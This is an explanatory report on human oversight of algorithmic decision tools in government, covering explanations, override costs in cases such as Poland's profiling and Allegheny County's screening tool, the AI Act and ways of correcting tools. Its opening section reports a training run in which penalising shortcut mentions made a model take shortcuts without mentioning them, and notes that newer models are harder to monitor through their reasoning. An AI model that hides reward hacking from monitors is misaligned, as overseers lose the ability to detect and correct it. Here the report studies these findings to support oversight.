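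Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, could in principle reveal more, such as the step at which the model chose the four-week period. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse: the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, a vendor's summary of that text, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each is further from the computation than the one before. A vendor's summary leaves out steps and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The texts can disagree even within one system. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports such disagreement between thinking text and final answers in open-weights models.

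The clearest recent evidence that a model's written reasoning can stop reflecting what it does comes from Google, which analysed a training run that penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

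Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning text. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often commercial products take shortcuts without mentioning them. But the comparison shows that a vendor's training choice, which no agency would see, can make reasoning text less informative without making the model behave better.

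The leading companies report that their newest models are harder to check this way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and said that the model can do far more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. None of the three companies publishes all five indicators that the paper proposes, and most published results come from the companies' own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found the same trend in its pre-release testing, reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make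 models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

Some evidence, however, suggests that a model's written reasoning can reflect what influenced its answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more than smaller ones do. Li and colleagues had an open-weights model look for security flaws in code, then suppressed the internal signal associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals.

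But a checker can still misjudge text that reflects the computation. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three other language models the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer, and asked it to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label in 42 per cent of cases, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53 per cent. Across the three models tested, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. An agency that plans to use a second model to check the first one's reasoning should therefore test the second model on cases with known errors.

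### The argument for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models, such as short rule lists and additive scores, instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which.

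Rudin holds that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful fields such as age or number of convictions. If so, the proposal would sacrifice little accuracy. For example, a three-line rule list using only age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin would put the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey that Rudin co-wrote, restates the proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model comes close in accuracy. Rudin and her colleagues expect that black boxes would rarely meet this standard.

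One objection is that this standard is almost impossible to meet, because failing to find a good simple model does not prove that none exists. An agency could reasonably accept a weaker duty, such as commissioning a serious attempt to build a simple model and publishing how it compares with the more complex one. The argument hardly applies to language models, because no short rule list can draft a letter or summarise a case file. It does give an agency a reason to keep the eligibility decision in a readable rule program and use the language model only to write the letter.

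Being able to read a model may not help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked lay people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple model. Participants who could see its factors and weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its estimate. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes research with child-welfare screeners in which even a simple model caused confusion if its factors were badly described. The screeners cared less about how the model worked than about why its results differed from their own judgments.

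These findings weaken the claim that readable models help individual operators check results better, but they are not evidence in favour of black boxes. An auditor with a week can read a list of weights and find the points for cooperativeness, even if a screener with a few minutes per call would miss them. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for risk scores built from a few dozen fields, provided the vendor lets somebody read the weights.

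### What happens when professionals see explanations

The most detailed test with working professionals took place in a public employment service in the EU, where counsellors must rate each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave counsellors in six job centres an XGBoost model's rating of low, medium or high, and the underlying risk score. In three randomly chosen centres, 79 counsellors also saw which six of the model's 95 factors had the largest Shapley values, while the 77 counsellors in the other centres saw no factors. All the counsellors could keep or replace the rating. The trial ran from October 2019 to June 2020, and in December 2021 the researchers checked who had remained unemployed.

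The researchers analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated high. The model tended to associate a college education with higher risk, whereas counsellors tended to lower the ratings of graduates. When college education was not among the six factors, the final ratings of counsellors who saw explanations were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those of colleagues who did not. When it was among them, the gap was 10.4 points wider, mostly because of cases in which the counsellor changed the rating. The researchers suggest that the disputed factor drew counsellors' attention away from everything else about the candidate.

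The trial had only six centres, and staff at different centres may treat graduates differently for reasons unrelated to explanations. The trial also overlapped with the pandemic, which may have changed how graduates fared. Wan and colleagues accept that in another setting the counsellors' belief could have been right and their disagreement useful. Still, the explanation did not improve accuracy even where it listed nothing the counsellors disputed.

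Wan and colleagues found in their earlier paper on the same trial that the explanation did raise counsellors' relative confidence when it listed factors they already believed in. That is a poor safeguard against a wrong rating, since the model may reflect the same mistaken belief the counsellor holds.

Research on recruitment has been similarly discouraging. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) studied HR managers who used recommendation software and found that counterfactual explanations and summaries of the model's criteria made their evaluations worse. Managers who rated their AI literacy as high were more likely to feel that explanations helped them, but they understood less. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, participants chose from the same recommendations once with real explanations and once with random ones. They rated the real explanations slightly higher,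 but the difference was not statistically significant.

An older experiment suggests how an explanation can make people less likely to catch errors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that people who had seen an automated aid miss soldiers in pictures, or detect soldiers who weren't there, stopped trusting even reliable aids. If someone explained why the aid might err, they relied on it more. That helps when the aid is good, but when it is bad, they accept more of its mistakes.

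Professionals can still add useful judgment to a score. A different paper titled *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial that varied whether child protection workers had an algorithm's risk score. Workers with the score did not investigate more of the highest-scoring children, but the children they did investigate turned out to be more vulnerable. The analysis found no significant benefit from following the score slightly more closely. The trial did not compare explanations, so the improvement may have come from what the workers already knew about the families.

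That knowledge takes years to acquire. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social-service practitioners, one participant worried that junior workers would not recognise poor output, while another said that people with long experience could tell that a suggestion "won't work". Before buying an explanation feature, an agency could test its own staff by giving new and experienced caseworkers the same forty old cases, with errors planted in ten, and showing the explanations to only half of each group. If those who see the explanations catch no more of the planted errors than those who don't, the feature is not working as a check, even if staff like it.

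## Rejecting a single result

An operator who notices a fault still has to act on it. In the invented housing case, the caseworker accepted the proposed refusal. If she had seen the two paydays, she might have rejected it, depending on how much work a rejection takes and who gets the blame if she is wrong.

### What an override costs the operator

Many tools present their proposal as the default, so one click confirms it. To reject it, the operator may have to open another form, pick a reason code, write a justification and wait for a supervisor's approval. Suppose accepting takes 10 seconds and rejecting takes 12 minutes. A caseworker who doubts the tool's proposals in five of the day's 40 cases needs an hour to reject them. If her manager has not allowed for that hour, she will probably accept some of them despite her doubts.

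Blame can matter more than time. When she accepts a wrong result, the mistake looks like the tool's, and her colleagues would have made it too. When she overrides a correct one, the log shows her name and her reasons. A simple model combines the two pressures. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong, B the benefit to her of correcting a mistake, L the blame for a mistaken override, and c the effort of overriding. She gains from an override only if:

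p × B > (1 − p) × L + c

If the benefit B equals the blame L and overriding takes no effort, she should override whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If the blame is three times the benefit, she has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the tool is wrong. If overriding also takes effort worth half the benefit, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent, and she will sign some results that she believes are probably wrong.

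Automation bias is a different problem, because the operator never comes to disagree with the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes it as following a tool without noticing or considering available information that would show the tool to be wrong. It produces errors of commission, such as refusing an allowance because the software proposed refusal, and errors of omission, such as never looking for a candidate the search left out. Studies reviewed in the paper found that complex tasks and time pressure make it worse, while accountability to others reduces it. Some users have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a good tool after seeing it make a mistake.

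Training might help a caseworker who overlooks the payment dates, but it will do little for one who has seen them and can't spare the 12 minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research has concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise a tool, including policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

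### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what officials should consider doing next in a migrant's case. According to the department's description, reproduced in a November 2024 notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, IPIC is a rule-based program. Its business rules include or exclude certain conditions to produce a recommendation. The department says this saves staff from searching for the next suitable record and leaves them more time for casework.

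Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year requesting documents about it. The training materials the group obtained mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

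Privacy International opposes how the Home Office uses the tool, and a design that favours acceptance does not show how often officials accept bad recommendations. The Home Office also has a legitimate use for written reasons, since they can reveal which rule misfires. It could collect them without favouring acceptance so much, for example by requiring a one-sentence explanation for a random tenth of acceptances as well, and by allowing the same amount of time to change either decision.

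In August 2025 the group filed a complaint with the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may therefore legally count as fully automated. The group had reported no outcome by the end of May 2026.

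### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor entered sixteen more during an interview. It gave the answers points, weighted the totals and compared them with fixed cut-offs. About a third of people were put in profile III, which shut them out of nearly all the usual programmes. Nobody could appeal against a profile, but the counsellor could change it, and Poland kept figures on how often staff disagreed with the software.

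Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Almost half (49.3 per cent) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. To make a change, they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

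*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of profiles were corrected. The 0.58 per cent figure comes from a 2015 ministry letter, written early in the tool's use, which may explain the difference.

Staff at Polish job centres did not necessarily agree with the profiling results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

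### Changing the inputs instead

Polish counsellors could disagree less openly, by adjusting the answers they entered or the profile itself. One question, about what made it hard for the person to take up work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. A counsellor told the researchers that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if employers were put off by the missing address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless client ended up in profile III, whatever the score. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the client expected.

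Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, give such workarounds as one reason the override rate is low. An altered answer needs no justification and triggers no warning. The record then shows the counsellor agreeing with the tool, and an auditor who relies on it will conclude that the tool suits its users.

Workarounds can help a client, but they can also do harm that nobody will notice. The counsellor who steers every homeless person into profile III cuts them off from most programmes. Because the ministry advised staff to hide the answer options, clients could not correct what the counsellor ticked. An agency can look for workarounds by logging each change to an answer and checking whether unusually many scores fall just past a cut-off, but it would be better to add homelessness to the list.

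Overrides in Poland had a deeper problem. The law called for assistance appropriate to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to split the unemployed 20–60–20 among the three profiles, and later 15–70–15, without any statistical analysis of needs. A counsellor who thought a profile was wrong was therefore judging it by a standard the software was not designed to meet. The government dropped profiling in 2019 after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on the procedural ground that a statute should have specified the personal data involved.

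### Workers who overruled the score in Allegheny County

Hotline workers in Allegheny County decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 they could see the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score while deciding. The software labelled a call a "mandatory screen-in" if a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more out of 20. A worker could still close the call without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

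De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions made before the launch with those made after it, up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 calls where workers had a choice. Workers and their supervisors rejected the mandatory label about a third of the time, investigating only 66 per cent of the calls that carried it.

A software fault had caused some database queries to return zeros wrongly, so the screen showed some scores that were too high or too low. The researchers used this fault as a further test by recalculating the scores the model should have shown. When a call carried the mandatory label only because of a miscalculation, workers rejected the label 43 per cent of the time. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with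 around 30 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because social workers accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, but 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

The study measures error against the model's own corrected score, which may be wrong about a child. Workers who ignored the screen would also have seemed to catch some errors, because the call and the case records contain many of the same warning signs. But workers did not ignore it, since the investigation rate for calls that met the criterion for the mandatory label rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent afterwards, while the overall rate stayed near 45 per cent.

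Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, so some families may have had an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland with a different pattern. Judges there tended to discount mistakenly harsh sentencing recommendations, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones.

The hotline workers had advantages that many operators lack. They had heard the call, they could look up the correct records in a separate system, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether workers hired since then would do as well.

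Two later studies looked at the same agency. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions and estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with 9 per cent for the workers' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. The findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers using the tool with workers who had no tool. Together, the findings suggest that full automation would have widened the gap, but not that the tool helped to close it.

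Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed the staff and watched them work. Workers drew on details of a family's situation that the model lacked. They also felt organisational pressure over how they used the score, and saw that it predicted long-term outcomes while they were concerned with whether a child was safe now. They therefore made some overrides because they were judging immediate safety, not because they thought the model had miscalculated the long-term risk.

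The county replaced the tool's original models with a second version in late 2018, so the evidence from the software fault concerns the earlier version. In early 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

Allegheny and Poland both made it harder to reject a result than to accept it, but Allegheny workers rejected the result in about a third of flagged calls, while Polish counsellors rejected less than 4 per cent of profiles. The rates are not directly comparable because the Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk calls, but effort alone probably can't explain so large a difference. The Allegheny workers had their own information about each case, and the county did not expect them to follow the score every time. The Polish counsellors had five minutes and could get the profile they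 wanted by choosing a different answer.

### Whether requiring human oversight makes things worse

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and claimed that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human in charge, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, also warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes.

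Allegheny is evidence against the general form of the first claim. Trained people caught errors in real cases with serious consequences, even when they needed a supervisor's permission. But they did so under favourable conditions, and they also missed many errors, following more than half of the mandatory labels that the fault produced.

The claim about legitimacy is better supported, and Poland is a good example. Counsellors there almost always followed the software's advice, but because they officially made the decision, the ministry could still describe the system as leaving the choice to staff.

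Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification before the tool goes into use. But good evidence about oversight comes from real use, as it did in Allegheny, so an agency may have to run a limited trial before it can justify using the algorithm. The argument is a reason not to accept an override button as proof that a tool is safe. It is not a reason to abolish overrides, because without them every miscalculated label in Allegheny would have led to an investigation.

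### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The vendor must build in oversight measures where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the agency to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people doing the overseeing must be able to:

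- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

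An agency that lets caseworkers override results in theory, but reprimands them for doing so, would struggle to show that it had met the authority requirement. But Article 14 does not specify how much time each case should get. It does not forbid a design that demands reasons only for rejecting a result, or require anyone to count overrides or check whether they were right. A vendor could claim to comply by adding a reject button to the tool and a paragraph about automation bias to the manual.

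The Act might also not cover two of the three tools described here, even if they were running in the EU once the duties begin. The Polish software applied points and cut-offs that people had chosen, and the Home Office says IPIC applies business rules, so the Act probably would not treat either as AI, as with the housing program.

Data protection law may reach further, because it applies according to how a decision is made, not the type of software used. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based "solely on an automated processing". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites European guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape the restriction by fabricating human involvement. Human oversight must be meaningful rather than token, though the consultation notes that nobody has yet fully defined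 what makes it meaningful. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies on it heavily. A record of staff accepting a tool's result in 99 of every 100 cases would therefore weaken an agency's claim that its staff really decide.

### How to tell whether overrides help

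An override rate does not show whether the overrides were right. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and operators override 60. Reviewers later find that 45 of these overrides replaced a wrong result with a right one, and 15 did the reverse.

| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted | 885 | 55 | 940 |
| Operator overrode | 15 | 45 | 60 |
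| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The final decisions contain 70 errors, 55 that the operators missed and 15 that they introduced, compared with 100 without overrides. If they had overridden 60 results at random, they would on average have corrected 6 errors and introduced 54, raising the total to 148. When only two results are possible, overriding reduces the number of errors whenever more than half of the overrides are right.

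A very low override rate can correct only a few errors. At Poland's early rate, operators would override about 6 of the 1,000 results. Even if they were right every time, about 94 errors would remain.

Some errors are also worse than others. If the 45 corrections each spared a family a needless visit, and the 15 mistakes each left a child in danger, the overrides probably did more harm than good. With these numbers, overrides do net harm whenever an introduced error is more than three times as bad as a corrected one. Averages can also hide unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An agency should therefore fill in the table separately for each group.

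Filling it in requires knowing which results were wrong. For a question of eligibility, an experienced reviewer can usually work this out from the file, preferably without seeing what the tool proposed or what the operator decided. Reviewing only the overrides would reveal the 45 and the 15 but not the 55 errors that operators let through, though agencies may be tempted to do so because overrides are few and each comes with a written reason. Finding the errors among accepted results requires a random sample of them, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 6 errors in 100 accepted cases, the Wilson formula gives a range of about 26 to 117 errors among all 940.

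Predictions are harder to check, because the decision often determines what anyone finds out. The county learned whether a family needed services when Allegheny's workers investigated a call, but if they overrode the label and closed the call, no social worker visited, and nothing on file distinguished a good override from a dangerous one. This is why the study's acceptance figures come only from investigated families. A later call about the same child is some evidence that the override was a mistake, but some harm is never reported to the hotline, and some calls are unfounded.

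The decision can also change the outcome. Suppose a tool predicts that a man will stay unemployed for a year, his counsellor gives him a training place, and he finds work in four months. The prediction may have been wrong, or the training may have worked. Even when a forecast of a 30 per cent risk is sound, about seven cases in ten will turn out well, so one case can't show whether the operator was right to reject the forecast.

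When cases reach operators roughly at random, an agency can compare the operators. If one group overrides the tool twice as often as another on similar cases, and fewer of its families come back with serious injuries, the extra overrides probably help. This comparison requires many cases, and an agency can learn little from it about any single override.

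## Changing how the tool behaves

Overriding the refusal in the invented housing case would help one woman, but not the next applicant whose employer pays every four weeks. Helping both requires changing the data, settings, rules or model.

### Eight changes in order of depth

The changes in this table range from those at the top, which barely alter the tool, to those at the bottom, which in effect create a new one.

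| Change | Who can usually make it | Access it needs | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct source data | The operator, or the office that keeps the register | Permission to edit the entry | Restore the old entry from the change log |
| Move a threshold | The agency, if the vendor exposes the setting | The configuration screen | Restore the old value |
| Edit a rule | The agency's rule writers, or the vendor | A rule editor or the source code | Reinstall the previous release |
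| Remove a factor | The vendor, or an agency that holds the model | The weights, and the training data for a new fit | Restore the previous model |
| Recalibrate a score to local data | The agency's statisticians, or the vendor | Past scores and local outcomes | Remove the conversion |
| Edit instructions or reference documents | The agency and the vendor, each for its own texts | The instructions and the document store | Restore the earlier text |
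| Fine-tune a language model | The vendor, or an agency with open weights or a hosted fine-tuning service | The weights or the service, plus example texts | Return to the earlier weights |
| Retrain a model | Whoever holds the training data and code, usually the vendor | Data, code and computing power | Return to the earlier weights, if somebody kept them |

Reversing a change restores the tool's earlier behavior but does not withdraw the letters it produced while the change was in effect, so an agency also needs a list of the cases each version processed.

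Correcting an entry can change the results for other months and in other programs that use it. Suppose the payroll office moves the woman's payment of 30 March into April so that she qualifies. Her next payday is 27 April, so April now contains two payments, and the program refuses her a month later. When an entry really is wrong, the agency should rerun every case and tool that used it and search the register for the same error.

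### Where to set a threshold

Suppose a risk score ranks 10,000 cases, of which 500 need a review. A looser threshold flags 1,500 cases, including 400 of the 500, while a stricter one flags 800, including 300 of the 500.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 800 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,100 | 500 |
| Missed | 100 | 200 |

The stricter threshold avoids 600 needless reviews but misses another 100 people who needed one. It is the better choice only if a missed case is less than six times as bad as a needless review. If a review means a phone call and a missed case means an injured child, almost anyone would choose the looser threshold. The stricter one looks better if a review freezes a family's benefit for two months and a missed case costs the agency €200.

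The data don't supply that ratio. An analyst who simply minimises the number of errors is treating both mistakes as equally bad, a ratio of one to one. The stricter threshold then produces fewer errors, 700 against 1,200, but flagging nobody produces only 500. The threshold is therefore a policy decision for somebody who answers to the public. The analyst's job is to give that person a table like this one, with separate figures for groups that the tool may treat differently.

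Replaying old cases shows how many a new threshold would flag. Estimating how many it would miss requires reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, and even a sample of 500 would turn up only about six of the looser threshold's misses. The table also assumes the reviews stay equally good, but reviewers who get 1,500 files instead of 800, with no extra colleagues, have about half as long for each.

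### Rules, factors and local calibration

One obvious fix for the housing program is to use average income over three months instead of income in a single calendar month. The woman had four paydays from January to March, so her average is €1,127 (845 × 4 ÷ 3), below the limit of €1,400. But the same change harms a father of one who earned €2,400 in both January and February and then lost his job. He qualified under the old rule because his March income was zero, but his three-month average is €1,600, so he no longer qualifies. Changing a rule can easily break cases that nobody had complained about, so testers have to rerun cases that used to come out right as well as the one that came out wrong.

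"Removing a factor" from a score can mean setting its weight to zero or refitting the model without it. Harald, the fictional waiter, had a total of −1.2 points, which gave him a 23 per cent chance of employment. Setting the 0.8-point penalty for health impairments to zero raises his total to −0.4 and his estimated chance to 40 per cent. This stops health from counting directly, but the score will probably overestimate the chances of people with impairments. Refitting the model without the health field changes the other weights too. People in poor health tend to have gaps in their employment, so the penalty for gaps would probably grow, and Harald's estimate might end up close to the original 23 per cent. With either method, testers have to keep the health field in their own data to check how the change affects the people it was meant to help.

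Recalibration changes what a score means without changing how it ranks people. Suppose a vendor's tool, built on another region's data, predicts a 30 per cent risk for some local people, but only 20 per cent of them have the outcome. As odds, 30 per cent is 0.43 to 1 and 20 per cent is 0.25 to 1, so the local odds are 0.58 times the predicted ones. If that ratio holds for every score, a predicted risk of 50 per cent, or 1 to 1, becomes 37 per cent (0.58 ÷ 1.58). The agency can do this without seeing the model's weights, and can test the conversion on cases it left out of the calculation. It needs many local cases with known outcomes, which a small office won't have.

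Recalibrating a tool can disrupt anything that relies on its scores. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital where one program estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first vendor recalibrates its program, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may then work worse, even though nobody has modified them, because their vendor tested them on the old scores. Recalibration can cause the same problem on a smaller scale when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 40 per cent, everyone whose estimate falls from 50 to 37 per cent is no longer flagged.

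### Changing a language model

The refusal letter gave the wrong deadline because the tool relied on an outdated guidance page, and the best repair is to replace the page. The agency could instead instruct the model that people have six weeks to object, but that would be wrong for benefits with a different objection period, and later searches could still find the outdated page. Instructions are easy to edit and undo, but reading one does not reveal all its effects. A sentence about deadlines can also change other parts of a letter, so testers should rerun old cases after each edit, as they would after a vendor's update.

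Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, such as 2,000 of the agency's own letters. It suits style and layout better than facts. If half the letters were written before the objection period changed, the model may learn both periods, and nobody can simply delete the wrong one from the weights. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities or safeguards that the examples don't cover, and the model may later repeat personal details from the letters. The agency therefore also has to test the model on tasks it did not mean to change.

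Retraining recalculates a model's weights. An agency will hardly ever retrain a general-purpose language model, but vendors routinely retrain risk scores. Retraining on recent cases is a problem because the tool has already influenced them. If workers mostly investigated families with high scores, the new training data will contain little evidence about what happened to the others. Schnurr also points out that retraining on the latest twelve months of job applications may change how well a tool performs for different demographic groups. A retrained model needs the same tests as a new purchase, with the old and new versions run on cases that neither was trained on and the results compared group by group.

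### Law written as executable rules

Officials who cannot read a program have to trust that its developers understood the law. Rules as code is an attempt to close this gap by publishing legislation or policy in a form that a computer can execute. Suppose the housing law says that an applicant whose normal monthly income exceeds the limit is not entitled to an allowance. The executable version might read:

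```
normal_income = total_pay(last_3_months) / 3
if normal_income > limit(household_size): refuse
```

An official who has never programmed can see that "normal" has become "the last three months", and can object or change the number of months. According to *Rules as Code (RaC)*, a page from the Australian government's web platform GovCMS, one benefit of writing rules as code is that governments can find ambiguities and unintended effects before a rule takes effect.

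Digital Government Hub's *Envisioning a Rules as Code Approach by the US Federal Government* (2022) proposes that federal policy officials and software developers write the official code for benefit rules together. Reviewers would read the regulation, the code, and a plain-language description of the logic side by side, and the officials and developers would keep testing and revising all three. States and service providers could then use the same code instead of each writing their own.

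In the Dutch student grants service, somebody might have noticed earlier that the designers had misread the travel-expense rules if their reading had appeared next to the statute. But a misreading in official code also spreads to every office that uses it, and code cannot settle questions that a statute leaves to an official's judgment.

Language models can do some of the work of translating rules into code. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a March 2025 report from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes four experiments with the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. It describes the understanding of how to use models for this task as still early. Models have improved greatly since then, which makes the code easier to write, but an official still has to decide what "normal income" means.

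### Concepts that an operator can correct

A concept bottleneck model lets people correct predictions made from images or free text, where rules as code does not help. It splits the prediction into two steps. The first part of the model estimates from the input x whether each of a list of human-readable concepts is present, c = g(x). The second part predicts the result from those concepts alone, y = f(c). For example, a job centre's model might process an interview note, mark "caring duties: no" and estimate the person's chance of finding work. A counsellor who knows that the person looks after his mother can change the mark to "yes", and the second part then recalculates the estimate.

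Correction works well in simulations. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a model that graded knee X-rays for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. When software replaced two of the ten concept values with the true ones, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a version trained to prioritize the final grade far above the concepts, entering true values made the error slightly larger. A concept's familiar name therefore does not guarantee that the model uses the concept as a person would.

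Gains also vary by task, and corrections can turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated corrections raised accuracy on a large collection of photographs from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent, but also changed 2.7 per cent of the right answers. On bird species, they changed 9.9 per cent of the right answers, though accuracy still rose. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tested correction on cancer imaging and measured the chance that a model ranks a diseased case above a healthy one. Correction raised this chance by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses. In all these simulations, the corrections came from an answer key, which caseworkers do not have.

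Studies with people are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology professionals to diagnose skin conditions and 104 other people to play blackjack. Participants' corrections often made the concepts more accurate but did not significantly improve the final decisions. Of 93 corrections in the skin study, only 14 changed the model's diagnosis.

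*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies, with 705 people. In the first, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76 per cent of the time alone, 81 per cent when they saw the model's answer, and 83 per cent when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences among the three assisted groups were not significant. But seeing fixed concepts did help with emails the model got wrong. People who saw them were right about 68 per cent of these emails, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

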